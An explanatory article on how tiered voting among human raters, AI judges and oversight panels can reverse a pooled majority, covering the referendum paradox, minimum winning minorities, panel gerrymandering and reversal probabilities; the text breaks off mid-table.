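# When tiered voting by human raters, AI judges and oversight panels reverses the majority

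## What does it mean for a tiered vote to reverse a majority?

In a tiered vote, evaluators vote within panels, and each panel's verdict then counts as a vote in a second stage. Parliaments whose members come from separate districts work this way, and so do some procedures developers use to train and check AI systems. The two-stage count can contradict a single count of the same ballots, even with only nine voters.

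Suppose the nine read an AI system's response and vote on whether it is safe. Four say yes and five say no. They sit in three panels of three, as follows.

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Panel 3 | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| No | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Verdict | yes | yes | no | no |

Nine people vote on a response in three panels of three. Two panels approve it by two votes to one and the third rejects it unanimously, so the response passes by two panels to one even though five of the nine people voted against it.

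Each of the nine is an evaluator, meaning anyone or anything that gives a verdict. A human evaluator is a rater, and an AI evaluator is a judge. A panel is a set of evaluators whose votes merge into one verdict before the next stage. The pooled vote, shown in the last column of the table, is a single count of all the individual ballots, weighted equally. The tiered vote is the count of the three panels' verdicts. A reversal occurs when the tiered vote and the pooled vote give opposite answers on the same ballots.

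The margin between the winning and losing shares changes too. In the pooled vote, "no" leads by five ninths to four ninths, or about 11 percentage points. In the tiered vote, "yes" leads by two thirds to one third, or about 33 points. An engineer who saw only the panels' verdicts would think "yes" had won fairly comfortably.

The reversal depends on how raters are assigned to panels, so it can disappear without anyone changing their vote. If a yes-voter from panel 2 swaps places with a no-voter from panel 3, the panels have two, one and one yes-votes, only panel 1 approves, and the tiered vote agrees with the pooled vote. With panels of equal size, a reversal requires at least nine raters. With unequal panels, five are enough, because two panels of one rater each, both voting yes, outvote a panel of three who all vote no.

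### Where AI developers count in stages

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the main method AI companies use to shape a model's behaviour with people's judgments. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the steps. People compare pairs of outputs and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, typically a neural network, to score responses in line with those choices, and use reinforcement learning to train the AI system to earn high scores. An AI judge is a language model that developers use in place of a person to grade or compare other models' responses.

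Judgments can be combined in stages at several points in AI training and oversight. Developers may collect votes from separate groups of raters, such as the experts and crowd workers whom *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares, and settle each group's verdict before they fit the reward model. They may take the majority verdict of a panel of judges from different model families, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes. They may also have a judge grade a response separately on each criterion in a rubric, then use a formula to combine the grades into a single reward, as in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026). In federated training, groups keep their preference data to themselves and send only scores to a central server. Oversight bodies can also be tiered. According to the European Commission's *Article 65* page, each EU member state has one representative on the European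 Artificial Intelligence Board, so Malta has as many as Germany.

A procedure that divides raters into groups is a tiered vote only if the groups' verdicts are then counted. According to *Hidden Consensus* (2026), the standard RLHF pipeline fits the reward model to pooled judgments, so it has no tiers unless someone adds them. A single panel of judges is likewise just a small pooled vote until its verdict enters a further count. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* treats a unanimous panel of three as high-confidence and a 2–1 split as medium-confidence, but a pipeline that passes only the winning answer to the next count loses this distinction. The reversal in the nine-rater case is due entirely to that loss.

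Federated training is a looser fit, because the groups send scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts. In *APPA*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2026) treat each country or demographic group as one participant, whose score reflects how closely the model's answer matches that group's opinions. The simplest rule they test averages these scores, weighting every group equally. A score keeps some of the information about strength of opinion that a verdict loses. If all groups had the same number of members and each reported its members' plain average, the average across groups would equal the average across people. The two averages can differ when group sizes differ. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025) argued that the choice of rule determines whose preferences the trained model prioritizes.

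### The referendum paradox

The theory of reversals comes from the study of elections. *Election Inversions by the U.S. Electoral College* (Miller, 2011) traces the first theoretical work to Kenneth May, who in 1948 tried to calculate how often reversals should occur. Half a century later, the political scientist Hannu Nurmi coined the name most common for them in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions.

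Nurmi wrote about consultative referenda, in which a government puts a question to the voters but parliament can still decide it differently. Nurmi (1997), in *Referendum Design*, called the resulting conflict between voters and parliament the "paradox of representation" and illustrated it with 99 voters. Nurmi (1998), in *Voting paradoxes and referenda*, renamed it the referendum paradox and used 100 voters and nine representatives, six from party A and three from party B. Each representative votes as most of his or her own supporters would.

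| Representatives | Supporters of each | Saying yes | Saying no | Vote in parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six from party A | 11 | 5 | 6 | no |
| Two from party B | 11 | 11 | 0 | yes |
| One from party B | 12 | 12 | 0 | yes |

In the referendum "yes" wins with 64 votes out of 100. In parliament "no" wins by 6 to 3. Six out of nine is exactly two thirds, so even a parliament that demanded a two-thirds majority for its decisions could have gone against 64% of the voters. (There is a ceiling on this, and it depends on how many panels there are and how large they are.)

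No one in the example seems to be at fault. The constituencies are as close to equal as 100 voters and nine seats allow. Nurmi counts only voters whose candidate won a seat, so no votes are wasted, and each representative follows the people who elected him or her. Nurmi argues that the right outcome depends on whom members of parliament represent. They have a moral reason to honour the referendum if they speak for the whole people, but not if they speak for their own supporters. He recommended making referenda binding so that the referendum and the parliamentary vote would not compete.

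According to Miller's history, May was working on the paradox fifty years before Nurmi, though for elections rather than referenda. Nurmi therefore went too far in presenting it as one that the literature had not discussed. Nurmi's contribution was to name the paradox and place it among the other paradoxes of voting.

In his setting, a referendum and a parliamentary vote on the same question also leave two public results, so anyone can see when they conflict. An AI pipeline might store only the panels' verdicts, in which case nobody can later reconstruct the pooled vote or detect a reversal.

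The popular vote is also public in national elections, where reversals are familiar. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, a course text revised in 2018, cites the British general election of 1951, which Labour lost despite winning more votes than the Conservatives, and the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2016. Commentators and theorists have never agreed on a term for such reversals. Miller (2012), in *Election Inversions Under Proportional Representation*, lists "misfire", "wrong winner", "majority deficit" and "representative inconsistency", among others, and prefers "election inversion".

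The term "compound majority paradox" has two senses. Feix, Lepelley and colleagues (2002), in *The Probability of Conflicts in a U.S. Presidential Type Election*, use it as another name for the referendum paradox. Miller's *Complexities of Majority Voting* uses it for a family of conflicts that arise when people take majority votes on top of majority votes. The wider sense is more useful because a single grid of ballots can produce several of these conflicts at once.

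Miller's grid has five columns of three entries, each a 1 or a 0. Two columns contain three 1s, and the other three contain a single 1 each, in different rows. If the columns are districts with three voters each, party 1 has nine of the 15 votes (60%) but carries only two of the five districts and loses the election. If the columns are instead five voters and the rows are three issues, the same entries produce both Anscombe's paradox, in which most voters are on the losing side of most issues, and Ostrogorski's, in which a party wins while holding the less popular position on every issue. In the 1999 book chapter *Compound Majority Paradoxes*, Nurmi suggests that the paradoxes in this family all bear, in a way, on the relative merits of direct and representative democracy.

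### Condorcet's cycles and Simpson's paradox

A tiered vote that reverses a majority is different from the best-known voting paradox, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. In Condorcet's paradox, three equal groups of voters rank three options. The first group ranks them A, B, C; the second B, C, A; the third C, A, B. Two groups out of three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority preference is therefore circular, and whichever option wins, most voters would have preferred another.

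A cycle needs at least three options, but the referendum paradox, as Nurmi points out, needs only one question with two possible answers. Limiting the choice to two options is the natural way to prevent cycles, and Nurmi recommended it for referenda, but it does not prevent reversals. A developer who asks raters only "is this safe?" or "is A better than B?" cannot get a cycle from any one of those questions, but can still get a reversal.

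Majority voting between two options is usually thought to be free of trouble, mainly because of May's 1952 theorem. As Miller sets it out, simple majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions: it ignores who cast which ballot, it treats both options alike, it ties only when one changed vote would break the tie, and it never counts a vote against the option that the vote supports. A tiered vote with an odd number of panels, an odd number of members in each, and no abstentions meets the last three. Since it can still disagree with the simple majority, it must violate the first, so its result can depend on who cast which ballot. In the trade of seats between panels 2 and 3, the totals stayed at four and five, but the verdict changed because different people held the ballots.

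Simpson's paradox is more closely related, although it concerns statistics rather than voting. A trend that appears within each part of a population can reverse in the population as a whole. Nurmi borrows an example from the mathematician Donald Saari in which some people with colds in two cities receive a treatment and others do not.

| Recovered | Evanston | Chicago | Both cities |
|---|---|---|---|
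| With treatment | 100 of 300 (33%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 150 of 400 (37.5%) |
| Without treatment | 30 of 100 (30%) | 140 of 300 (47%) | 170 of 400 (42.5%) |

Treated people do better than untreated people in each city but worse overall. Nurmi sees the same sort of mistake in this case and the referendum paradox, an invalid inference from the parts to the whole. In the referendum paradox, someone who knows that six of nine constituencies lean towards "no" is tempted to conclude that the country does too.

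The resemblance has limits, though. In Saari's example, both cities show the same result and the total shows the opposite. Panels cannot all oppose the total in this way, because if "yes" has more votes than "no" in every panel, it also has more votes in the sum. A reversal therefore always leaves at least one panel on the side of the pooled majority (panel 3 in the nine-rater case, party B's constituencies in Nurmi's). Saari's example also depends on uneven groups, with most of the treated patients in the city where fewer people recovered, whereas a reversal can happen with panels of identical size. *De-paradox Tree* (2026), a paper on detecting Simpson's paradox in data, extends the name to cases where some subgroups follow the overall trend and others oppose it, and reversals seem closer to these cases.

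### From voters to AI evaluators

Applying this theory to AI evaluators is partly inference. Conitzer and colleagues wrote in 2024 that few researchers had applied computational social choice to AI alignment. Researchers have since begun to analyse RLHF as a kind of election. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes how fitting a reward model to many people's comparisons can behave like the Borda count, which gives options points according to their rank, and so can depart from what a majority prefers. This can happen even when all votes are counted together, so any effect of tiers would be additional.

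The arithmetic is the same whether the voters are citizens, raters or judges. If an option gets 2, 2 and 0 votes in three groups of three, it wins two of the groups with only four of the nine votes. Estimates of how often such reversals happen transfer less well from elections, because they depend on how opinion clusters inside the groups. In elections that clustering comes from geography, while a developer can fill panels at random, by profession or by country.

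It is also not obvious that the pooled majority deserves the same deference as Nurmi's 64 voters, who were stating their own preferences and are the authority on them. Whether a response is safe may have a correct answer, and if it does, the five raters who said no could be wrong.

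## Why does it happen, and how large a majority can be overturned?

A tiered vote can contradict the pooled vote for two reasons. A panel's verdict leaves out its margin, so a panel that splits 2–1 counts as much as one that votes 3–0. Panels of different sizes may also carry equal weight, which gives each member of a small panel more influence than each member of a large one. Lost margins alone reversed the nine raters' vote, but the two causes often act together, and fixing one can leave the other in place.

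### Lost margins and unequal weights

Suppose 100 raters, split into one group of 60 and two groups of 20, choose between responses A and B. The table shows A's share of the vote when its support is strong and when it is weak.

| | Strong support for A | Weak support for A |
|---|---|---|
| Group of 60 | 90% | 70% |
| Each group of 20 | 40% | 30% |
| Pooled vote | 70% | 54% |
| Groups that A wins | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
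| Average of the three shares | 57% | 43% |

When A has strong support, it gets 54 votes from the large group and 8 from each small one, 70 in all, but B wins two of the three groups. Having each group report its vote shares instead of its winner is enough to undo this reversal, because A's average share is 57%.

Averaging the shares is not enough when support is weak. A still has a pooled majority, with 42 of 60 votes in the large group and 6 of 20 in each small one, but the average of its shares is only 43% because each group counts equally regardless of size. Weighting the shares by group size would correct this, but that calculation is the same as the pooled vote.

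The gap between the pooled share and the plain average exactly equals the covariance between group size and group share (a measure of how far the two rise together) divided by the average group size. If A's share neither rises nor falls with group size, the gap is zero, however unequal the groups are. In the table, the large group likes A far more than the small groups do, and the gap is 13 percentage points with strong support and 11 with weak. For a developer who averages scores from groups of very different sizes, the main concern is therefore whether opinion varies with group size.

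Weighting each group's verdict by its size can still reverse the majority. It would work in both columns of the table, because the group of 60 would outvote the other two together. But if groups of 40, 30 and 30 give A 100%, 40% and 40% of their votes, A loses by 60 to 40 despite having 64 of the 100 votes, because B wins both groups of 30.

Miller's work on the American Electoral College separates the same two causes. Nearly all states give their whole block of electoral votes to the candidate who wins the state. Miller calls the results of this "distribution effects", since a narrow win earns the same block as a wide one, and uses "apportionment effects" for mismatches between a state's electoral votes and the number of ballots cast there. In a set of slides, *Election Inversions and the U.S. Electoral College*, Miller (2010) considers a plan under which states would split their electoral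 votes in exact proportion to the ballots. This would remove distribution effects, but a candidate who did very well in small or low-turnout states could still win with fewer popular votes. Reversals become impossible only if each state's electoral votes are also exactly proportional to its turnout, which would make the system essentially a national popular vote.

Correcting the extra weight of small states, which critics of the Electoral College often blame for reversals, would not by itself have prevented every reversal. Miller recalculated past elections with electoral votes exactly proportional to the ballots in each state. The correction removes the reversals of 1876 and 2000, leaves the one in 1888, and creates a new one in 1916.

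In the election of 1860, the two causes worked in opposite directions. Abraham Lincoln won with just under 40% of the popular vote against three rivals. Miller finds that he would still have won, by 169 electoral votes to 134, if all the opposing votes, about 60% of the total, had gone to a single candidate, so a divided opposition does not explain the result. Unequal weights favoured the opposition, since southern states had more electoral votes per ballot, partly because the constitution counted three fifths of the enslaved population when allotting seats. The lost margins outweighed this advantage, because the opposition took the slave states with practically every vote while Lincoln's wins in the northern states were mostly modest.

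Margins also disappear when developers run one model several times and keep the most common answer. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models emulate the voters in three American presidential elections. At its simplest level of control, the model runs several times for each voter and the majority answer becomes that voter's vote, so the runs act as a small panel. Improving the model's estimate for a voter then changes the group total only if the estimate crosses 50%, in which case the total changes by a whole vote. If every voter in a group chose A in 60% of runs, the majority method would tend to record unanimous support for A, while averaging the probabilities would record 60%.

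The paper also proves that if several predictors each estimate a group's share to within some error of the truth, any weighted average of their estimates is within the same error, a guarantee that doesn't hold for majority votes.

### The smallest minority that can win

With equal panels, lost margins can do only so much damage. Take g panels of k evaluators each, with both numbers odd so that no vote ties. An option that wins with as few votes as possible wins a bare majority of the panels, (g+1)/2 of them, by a bare majority of (k+1)/2 votes in each. It gets no votes anywhere else. The smallest winning minority is therefore

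((g+1)/2) × ((k+1)/2).

Dividing by the total of g × k evaluators gives its share, ¼ × (1 + 1/g) × (1 + 1/k). Both brackets shrink towards 1 as g and k grow, so the share falls towards a quarter without reaching it.

| Panels × members | Smallest winning minority | Share | Majority it defeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 4 of 9 | 44% | 5 |
| 5 × 5 | 9 of 25 | 36% | 16 |
| 9 × 9 | 25 of 81 | 31% | 56 |
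| 101 × 101 | 2,601 of 10,201 | 25.5% | 7,600 |

Miller calls the limit the "25%–75% rule" and traces it to a passing remark by the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider in 1942 and a more formal treatment by May in 1948.

For a fixed number of evaluators, the largest majority can be overturned when the number of panels is about equal to the number of evaluators in each. With nine panels of nine, 25 people can prevail over 56, but if the same 81 people are split into three panels of 27, or 27 panels of three, an option needs at least 28 votes to win. Very small panels limit how large a majority can be overturned, because even a bare majority of a small panel is a large share of it. In a panel of three, a bare majority is two-thirds, so an option that wins through panels of three has more than a third of all the votes, however many panels there are.

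Adding tiers reduces the share of votes needed to win. When each panel's verdict counts as one vote in the next tier, an option needs only a bare majority at each tier, and these fractions multiply. In groups of three, 4 of 9 votes can win with two tiers, 8 of 27 (30%) with three, and 16 of 81 (20%) with four. With large groups, the share falls towards (1/2)^L for L tiers, which is 12.5% for three tiers and about 6% for four. In a group of 81 evaluators, 41, 25 or 16 of them can therefore control the outcome, depending on whether they vote in one tier, two tiers of nine or four tiers of three.

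An even number of votes can produce a tie, and the rule for breaking ties can bias the final result. If four panels of four vote on whether to approve a response, and every tie counts as a rejection, two no-votes can make a panel reject and two such panels can make the final count reject, so four people can block twelve. *Dictatorship from majority rule voting* (2000), which uses tools from physics to analyze hierarchies of small committees, found that an ordinary local bias moves the winning threshold away from 50%. In a tall hierarchy of randomly filled groups of four, with ties going to "no" at every level, "yes" needs about 77% support before it becomes likely to win at the top.

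### When the limit disappears

The one-quarter minimum holds only when panels are equal in size. With panels of 3, 3 and 93, an option can win the two small panels 2–1 and lose the large one 93–0. It then wins the tiered vote with 4 of the 99 votes.

When panels differ in size, there is in general no minimum share of the vote that the winner must have. Bachrach, Lev and colleagues, in *Misrepresentation in District Voting*, measure the distortion as the ratio of votes for the most popular option to votes for the actual winner. They imagine a bare majority of districts with one voter each, all for one candidate, and the remaining districts with a huge number of voters each, all for the other. The ratio grows without limit as the large districts grow. Their more ordinary example has seven equal districts, where one party takes 60% of the vote in four and none in the other three, and wins with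 about 34% of all votes. They point out that the problem can arise in any decision process with several levels, such as an automated car in which each family of sensors produces its own conclusion before the conclusions are combined.

Even with panels of equal size, a response can win with a smaller share of the votes when judges choose among more than two options. If judges pick the best of four responses, one response can win a panel with just over a quarter of its votes and the final count with just over a quarter of the panels, which is about a sixteenth of all the votes. Bachrach and colleagues prove that when the option with the most votes wins at both stages, the worst-case distortion grows with the square of the number of options. If the final winner must carry more than half the panels, the distortion grows only in proportion to the number of options. So a developer who asks panels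 to choose the best of many answers is much less protected against a minority deciding the result than one who asks them to compare two, unless the final stage requires an outright majority.

### How large a majority is safe?

The same formula also gives the size of majority that no arrangement of equal panels can overturn. Nurmi worked it out for a parliament whose members each have the same number of supporters. He subtracted the smallest winning minority from the total number of voters, and the result approaches three quarters of the voters as the constituencies grow. Strictly, this is the largest majority that can still lose, so a majority needs one more vote to be safe. With 25 evaluators in five panels of five, a majority of 16 can still lose, so 17 are needed to guarantee a win.

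This generalizes to any split among the panels. If a share q of equal-sized panels backs the verdict, almost half the members of each of those panels can oppose it, as can every member of the remaining panels. At most 1 − q/2 of the voters can therefore oppose the verdict. That limit is three quarters when the panels split almost evenly, two thirds when two thirds of them agree, and still just over a half when nearly all agree.

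Nurmi's second result follows from the middle case. If panels are equal, two thirds of the voters and two thirds of the panels cannot take opposite sides. In the example where parliament votes 6–3 for "no" against 64 yes-voters, 64 is the most yes-voters possible. Each of the six opposing members needs at least six no-voters among eleven supporters, so at least 36 of the 100 voters must vote no. The limit is lower for smaller panels. With panels of three, if the majority of voters and the opposing majority of panels are the same size, neither can exceed 60%.

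Someone who sees only a lopsided final count can take little reassurance from this result. In another of Nurmi's examples, 200 members of parliament have 15,000 supporters each. In 199 constituencies "no" leads by 7,501 to 7,499, and in the last one every voter votes "yes". Parliament would vote 199 to 1 for "no", although "yes" leads by 14,602 votes among the three million voters. When panels are nearly unanimous, a large majority of the pooled individual votes can't be on the other side, but a small majority still can.

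### Supermajorities and vetoes

Requiring more than a bare majority of the panels makes it harder for a minority to approve something and easier for a minority to block it. The figures below are for nine panels of nine evaluators, with each panel deciding by simple majority unless the rule states otherwise.

| Approval requires | Fewest yes-votes that can approve | Fewest no-votes that can block |
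|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 panels | 25 of 81 (31%) | 25 of 81 (31%) |
| 6 of 9 panels | 30 of 81 (37%) | 20 of 81 (25%) |
| All 9 panels | 45 of 81 (56%) | 5 of 81 (6%) |
| 7 of 9 panels, each by 7 of 9 votes | 49 of 81 (60%) | 9 of 81 (11%) |

A two-thirds requirement at the final stage still lets 30 evaluators approve a response that 51 oppose. To guarantee that every approved response has the support of a majority of all evaluators, the required shares at the two stages must multiply to at least a half. Requiring about 71% at both stages is enough, as is requiring every panel to approve.

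Requiring every panel to approve a response gives each panel a veto. A minority of raters can't then force an approval, since a response that wins a majority in every panel also wins a majority overall. But five people in one panel can block a response that the other 76 support. A developer may want this when checking for dangerous outputs, because wrongly blocking a response usually does less harm than wrongly releasing one. In a comparison between two harmless writing styles, it would mostly protect whichever style the developer started with. Miller makes the general point that supermajority rules favour the status quo, and so give up the equal treatment of options that May's theorem attributes to simple majority rule.

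Setting the threshold on the pooled vote is no easier. Nurmi thought a three-quarters requirement was so demanding that its main practical use was to prompt people to look for other ways to avoid the paradox.

### Choosing who sits on which panel

The smallest winning minority is a worst case that randomly filled panels seldom approach, but someone who knows how the evaluators are likely to vote can aim for it. Politicians do this when they gerrymander, redrawing electoral districts to their own advantage, which Nurmi describes as a strategic use of the referendum paradox. *Agentmandering* (2025), which uses AI agents to negotiate district maps, names two common tactics, "packing", which concentrates opponents in a few districts where most of their votes are surplus, and "cracking", which spreads them thinly over many districts where they lose.

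Both tactics work on evaluators. Suppose an organiser wants 25 evaluators to approve a response that only nine of them like. The organiser puts ten of the 16 opponents into two panels of five, which reject the response unanimously. Each of the other three panels has three supporters and two opponents, so the response passes by three panels to two. An auditor who checked only panel sizes and verdicts would find nothing wrong, because the panels are equal in size and each follows its own majority.

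Computer scientists study this as "control by partition of voters". *More Natural Models of Electoral Control by Partition* (Erdélyi, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2014) analyses a slightly different procedure, in which two groups vote separately and everyone then votes between the groups' winners. In one example, candidate p has five supporters, a has six and b has three. The organiser puts four p-voters and three a-voters in one group, where p wins. The other group has three votes for a, three for b and one for p. The tie between a and b eliminates both, so p wins overall unopposed.

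The two groups in that example have seven members each, but requiring equal sizes is a weak defence. Erdélyi and colleagues show that for several common voting rules, including the one where the option with the most first choices wins, a computer can still efficiently find a successful partition whenever one exists. Requiring certain voters to stay together is often a better obstacle, since it can make the problem NP-complete, meaning that no one knows a method that is fast in every case. They stress that this is a worst-case result, and that quick approximate methods often do well on such problems. With two options and a plain count of panel verdicts, the organiser hardly needs a computer, because if there are enough supporters, they only need a bare majority of the seats on a bare majority of the panels.

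With more tiers, a smaller minority can win if its supporters are carefully placed. *Geometric Vulnerability of Democratic Institutions Against Lobbying* (Galam, 2017) studied hierarchies in which small groups elect representatives, tier by tier, up to a single president. When members join the bottom groups at random, the hierarchy protects the majority. An option with 30% support has a 22% chance of winning one group of three and, by the same formula, only about a 0.5% chance of winning at the top of a four-tier hierarchy. Yet 16 well-placed supporters among the 81 people at the bottom, or 20% of them, would win for certain. Galam warns that a tiny lobby could take the presidency this way while every group followed majority rule, and that no one can currently identify such a placement.

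A "tiny" minority can win only if there are many tiers, though. With groups of three, the minority needs 20% of the bottom places in a four-tier hierarchy and 1.7% in a ten-tier one. A plan that uses the bare minimum is also fragile. With 25 evaluators, all nine supporters must vote as expected. If each does so with 95% probability and no opponent changes sides, the plan succeeds only 63% of the time. An organiser would want some votes in reserve, and would find it hard to make one fixed assignment work across thousands of questions on which people divide differently.

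Votes may be easier to predict in AI pipelines than in elections. A developer often has a long record of each rater's past choices, and can run AI judges on the same responses before deciding how to group the judges. The developer could then draw up panels after the votes are known, which an electoral commission cannot do.

*Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) surveys ways people could bias an AI system that is meant to follow society's combined values. They could change who counts, how the system measures each person's values, or how it combines them. Baum lists gerrymandering under the third. Outsiders might also hack the system or deceive its designers. If AI systems counted as members of society, someone could copy them in large numbers to dominate the result. Baum supports these possibilities with analogies from politics and notes that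 few such systems existed outside research in 2024.

Raters can also manipulate the result by misreporting their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* treats annotators as strategic once they understand how developers combine their answers, and recommends designing the incentives, the sampling and the counting rule together. However, an organiser who picks the panels can manipulate the result even when every rater votes honestly.

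Baum points out that a designer can choose an ethically defensible method for a bad reason. Grouping raters by country, by profession or at random is easy to justify. A designer who knows the ballots could try each grouping, keep the one that gives the preferred answer, and defend it afterwards with a respectable argument. Fixing the rule before anyone votes removes that particular opportunity.

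## How often should reversals be expected?

When nobody arranges the panels to favour one side, the chance of a reversal depends mostly on how close the pooled vote is. A developer who has kept the ballots can calculate that chance exactly, without modelling how raters decide. With the pooled count held fixed and raters assigned to panels at random, the chance is the fraction of possible assignments in which the tiered vote reverses the pooled majority.

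### Dealing raters into panels at random

In the earlier example of nine raters in three panels of three, four yes-votes can fall on the nine seats in 126 equally likely ways. "Yes" wins only if two panels have two yes-votes each. There are three ways to choose those panels and three ways to choose the two yes-voters in each. That makes 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 arrangements out of 126, so the chance of a reversal is 21%, compared with zero when there are only three yes-votes.

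For 25 raters in five panels of five, the same kind of counting gives these figures.

| Yes-votes out of 25 | Pooled margin | Arrangements that reverse it | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28 points | 10,000 of 2,042,975 | 0.5% |
| 10 | 20 points | 115,000 of 3,268,760 | 3.5% |
| 11 | 12 points | 610,500 of 4,457,400 | 13.7% |
| 12 | 4 points | 1,834,250 of 5,200,300 | 35.3% |

When votes are assigned to groups at random, a minority of nine, the smallest that can win, wins about once in 200 tries. A minority of 12 wins more than a third of the time, so nearly all the risk of a reversal comes from close votes.

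As the number of raters grows, a vote must be closer to be at risk of reversal. With many large panels, the chance of reversal depends on the pooled lead in votes divided by the square root of the number of raters. Suppose 10,201 raters sit in 101 panels of 101. A split of 50.5% to 49.5% is a lead of about 101 votes, the square root of 10,201, and the panels reverse it roughly 9% of the time. They reverse a split of 51% to 49% only about 0.4% of the time.

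The same arithmetic applies to a machine with spare parts, which might keep running as long as most of its parts work, or as long as most of its groups of parts do. *Signatures of indirect majority systems* compares the two designs using a signature, a list of the probabilities that the machine stops at the first failure of a part, at the second, and so on. Similarly, if nine raters all start at "yes" and switch to "no" one at a time in random order, the pooled verdict always flips at the fifth switch. The tiered verdict flips at the fifth switch 57% of the time, and otherwise at the fourth or sixth with equal probability.

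The analysis so far starts from a known vote count. Estimating how often reversals happen over thousands of questions also requires knowing how often the pooled vote is close, and election theorists have mostly relied on assumptions about this.

### When neither side has an advantage

Feix and colleagues compare two assumptions about voters in panels of equal size. In the coin-toss model, known as "impartial culture", each voter independently picks a side with probability one half, so large panels all split close to 50–50. In the uniform-share model, each panel's level of support is independently drawn and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0% to 100%, so a 90–10 vote is as common as an even split.

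| Number of large panels | Coin toss | Uniform shares |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.2% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 18.1% | 14.3% |
| Many (odd number) | 20.6% | 16.7% |

For three panels, the coin-toss figure comes from geometry. Each panel's yes-lead is a number, positive if "yes" is ahead in that panel and negative if it is behind, and the three leads are the coordinates of a point in space. In large panels the leads are independent and follow the same bell curve around zero, so the points form a cloud that is equally dense in every direction from the centre. Whether a point is a reversal depends only on its direction, so the chance of a reversal is the share of all directions that produce one.

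Panels 1 and 2 vote yes but the pooled vote is no when the leads of panels 1 and 2 are positive and the sum of all three leads is negative. Each of these three conditions confines the point to one side of a plane through the centre, so together they confine it to a cone. The cone cuts a triangle with angles of 90°, 54.7° and 54.7° out of a sphere around the centre. The area of a triangle on a sphere is proportional to the amount by which the sum of its angles exceeds 180°. That excess is 19.5° here, and the whole sphere is 720° on the same scale, so the cone takes up 2.7% of all directions. There are six such cones, one for each pair of panels and each verdict, and together they take up 16.2%.

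In the uniform-share model, every combination of three shares is equally likely, so a cube replaces the sphere. Each of the six kinds of reversal fills a pyramid with 1/48 of the cube's volume, so the probability of a reversal is 6/48, or one eighth.

Lepelley, Merlin and Rouet (2011), in *Three ways to compute accurately the probability of the referendum paradox*, responded to a published suggestion that the limiting probability in Feix and colleagues' paper could be wrong. They explained the source of the disagreement and offered further ways to do the calculation. The five-panel figure for uniform shares, at least, is easy to confirm by hand. The panels split 3–2 with probability 20/32, and the two losing panels then have the larger combined lead in 27 of 120 cases. They split 4–1 with probability 10/32, and the lone panel's lead then exceeds the combined lead of the other four in 1 of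 120 cases. The total probability of a reversal is 55/384, or 14.3%, as Feix and colleagues found.

Feix and colleagues estimated by simulation that, with many panels, reversals occur about 20.5% of the time for coin tosses and about 16.5% for uniform shares. *The Theoretical Shapley-Shubik Probability of an Election Inversion* (de Mouzon, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) corrects these figures slightly, giving exact limits of 20.595% and one sixth. May had already proved the one-sixth result in 1948.

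The risk of a reversal goes up with the number of panels. Larger samples usually give more reliable answers because they reveal which side has an underlying advantage, but in these models neither side has one. Adding panels makes both the pooled lead and the count of panels won by each side vary more, without making the two more closely correlated. The correlation r between a panel's lead and its verdict is about 0.80 with coin tosses and 0.87 with uniform shares. With many panels, the chance that the two totals favor opposite sides is arccos(r)/π, which is 20.6% for coin tosses and 16.7% for uniform shares.

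Reversals are less common with small panels. If each rater votes by coin toss, nine raters in three panels of three produce a reversal 10.5% of the time, and 25 raters in five panels of five produce one 15.3% of the time. In the 25-rater case, 95% of the reversals occur when the pooled vote is 13–12 or 14–11.

With an even number of panels, leaving out ties greatly understates the chance of a reversal. Feix and colleagues put that chance at only 4.2% for four large panels whose members vote by coin toss, but this excludes the 37.5% of cases in which the panels tie 2–2. If another coin toss settles each tie, the option that lost the pooled vote wins half of them, and the chance that the final verdict contradicts the pooled vote rises to 23%.

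### When all panels share the same lean

In both of these models, panels vote independently of one another, which panels of raters seldom do. If 90% of one randomly chosen panel finds a response harmful, the next panel will very probably agree.

De Mouzon and colleagues calculated the chance of a reversal when every voter in every panel shares one level of support, which is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%, and the voters decide independently once it is set. With three panels of n voters each, the chance is about 0.131/√n for large n, or 1.3% for panels of 101 and 0.13% for panels of 10,001. They estimated the constant numerically, using panels of up to about 100 million voters, and proved upper and lower bounds that are consistent with it. They credit Kikuchi with a proof that the chance approaches zero for any number of panels and any mix of sizes, as long as all the panels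 grow.

The risk falls because a level of support chosen this way is rarely close to 50%. In large panels, the pooled and tiered votes can realistically disagree only when support is within a narrow range around 50%, and that range shrinks as the panels grow.

| | Coin toss | Uniform shares, unrelated panels | One shared level of support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three panels of 3 | 10.5% | 9.4% | 4.3% |
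| Five panels of 5 | 15.3% | 13.2% | 4.1% |
| Three very large panels | 16.2% | 12.5% | close to 0% |

The 4.3% for nine raters follows from the random deals. With one shared level of support, all ten pooled counts, from zero to nine yes-votes, are equally likely. Only counts of four and five can produce a reversal, and each does so 21% of the time. The model therefore makes close votes less common without changing how often a close vote is reversed.

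### A lean and a spread

On many questions, panels share a lean but also differ from one another. Feix and colleagues describe this with two numbers. The lean, E, is how far average support is from one half. The spread, D, is the most a panel's support can differ from that average in either direction, with every level in the range equally likely. With a lean of 2 percentage points and a spread of 10, panel support ranges from 42% to 62%.

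The risk of a reversal depends on the lean E and the spread D only through their ratio, p = E/D. A panel's support is ½ + E + D × u, where u is between −1 and 1, so the panel votes yes if u is above −p. When panels are large and equal in size, the pooled vote is yes if the average u across panels is above −p. Doubling both E and D therefore does not change the risk.

| p | Average support if D is 10 points | Three panels | 51 panels |
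|---|---|---|---|
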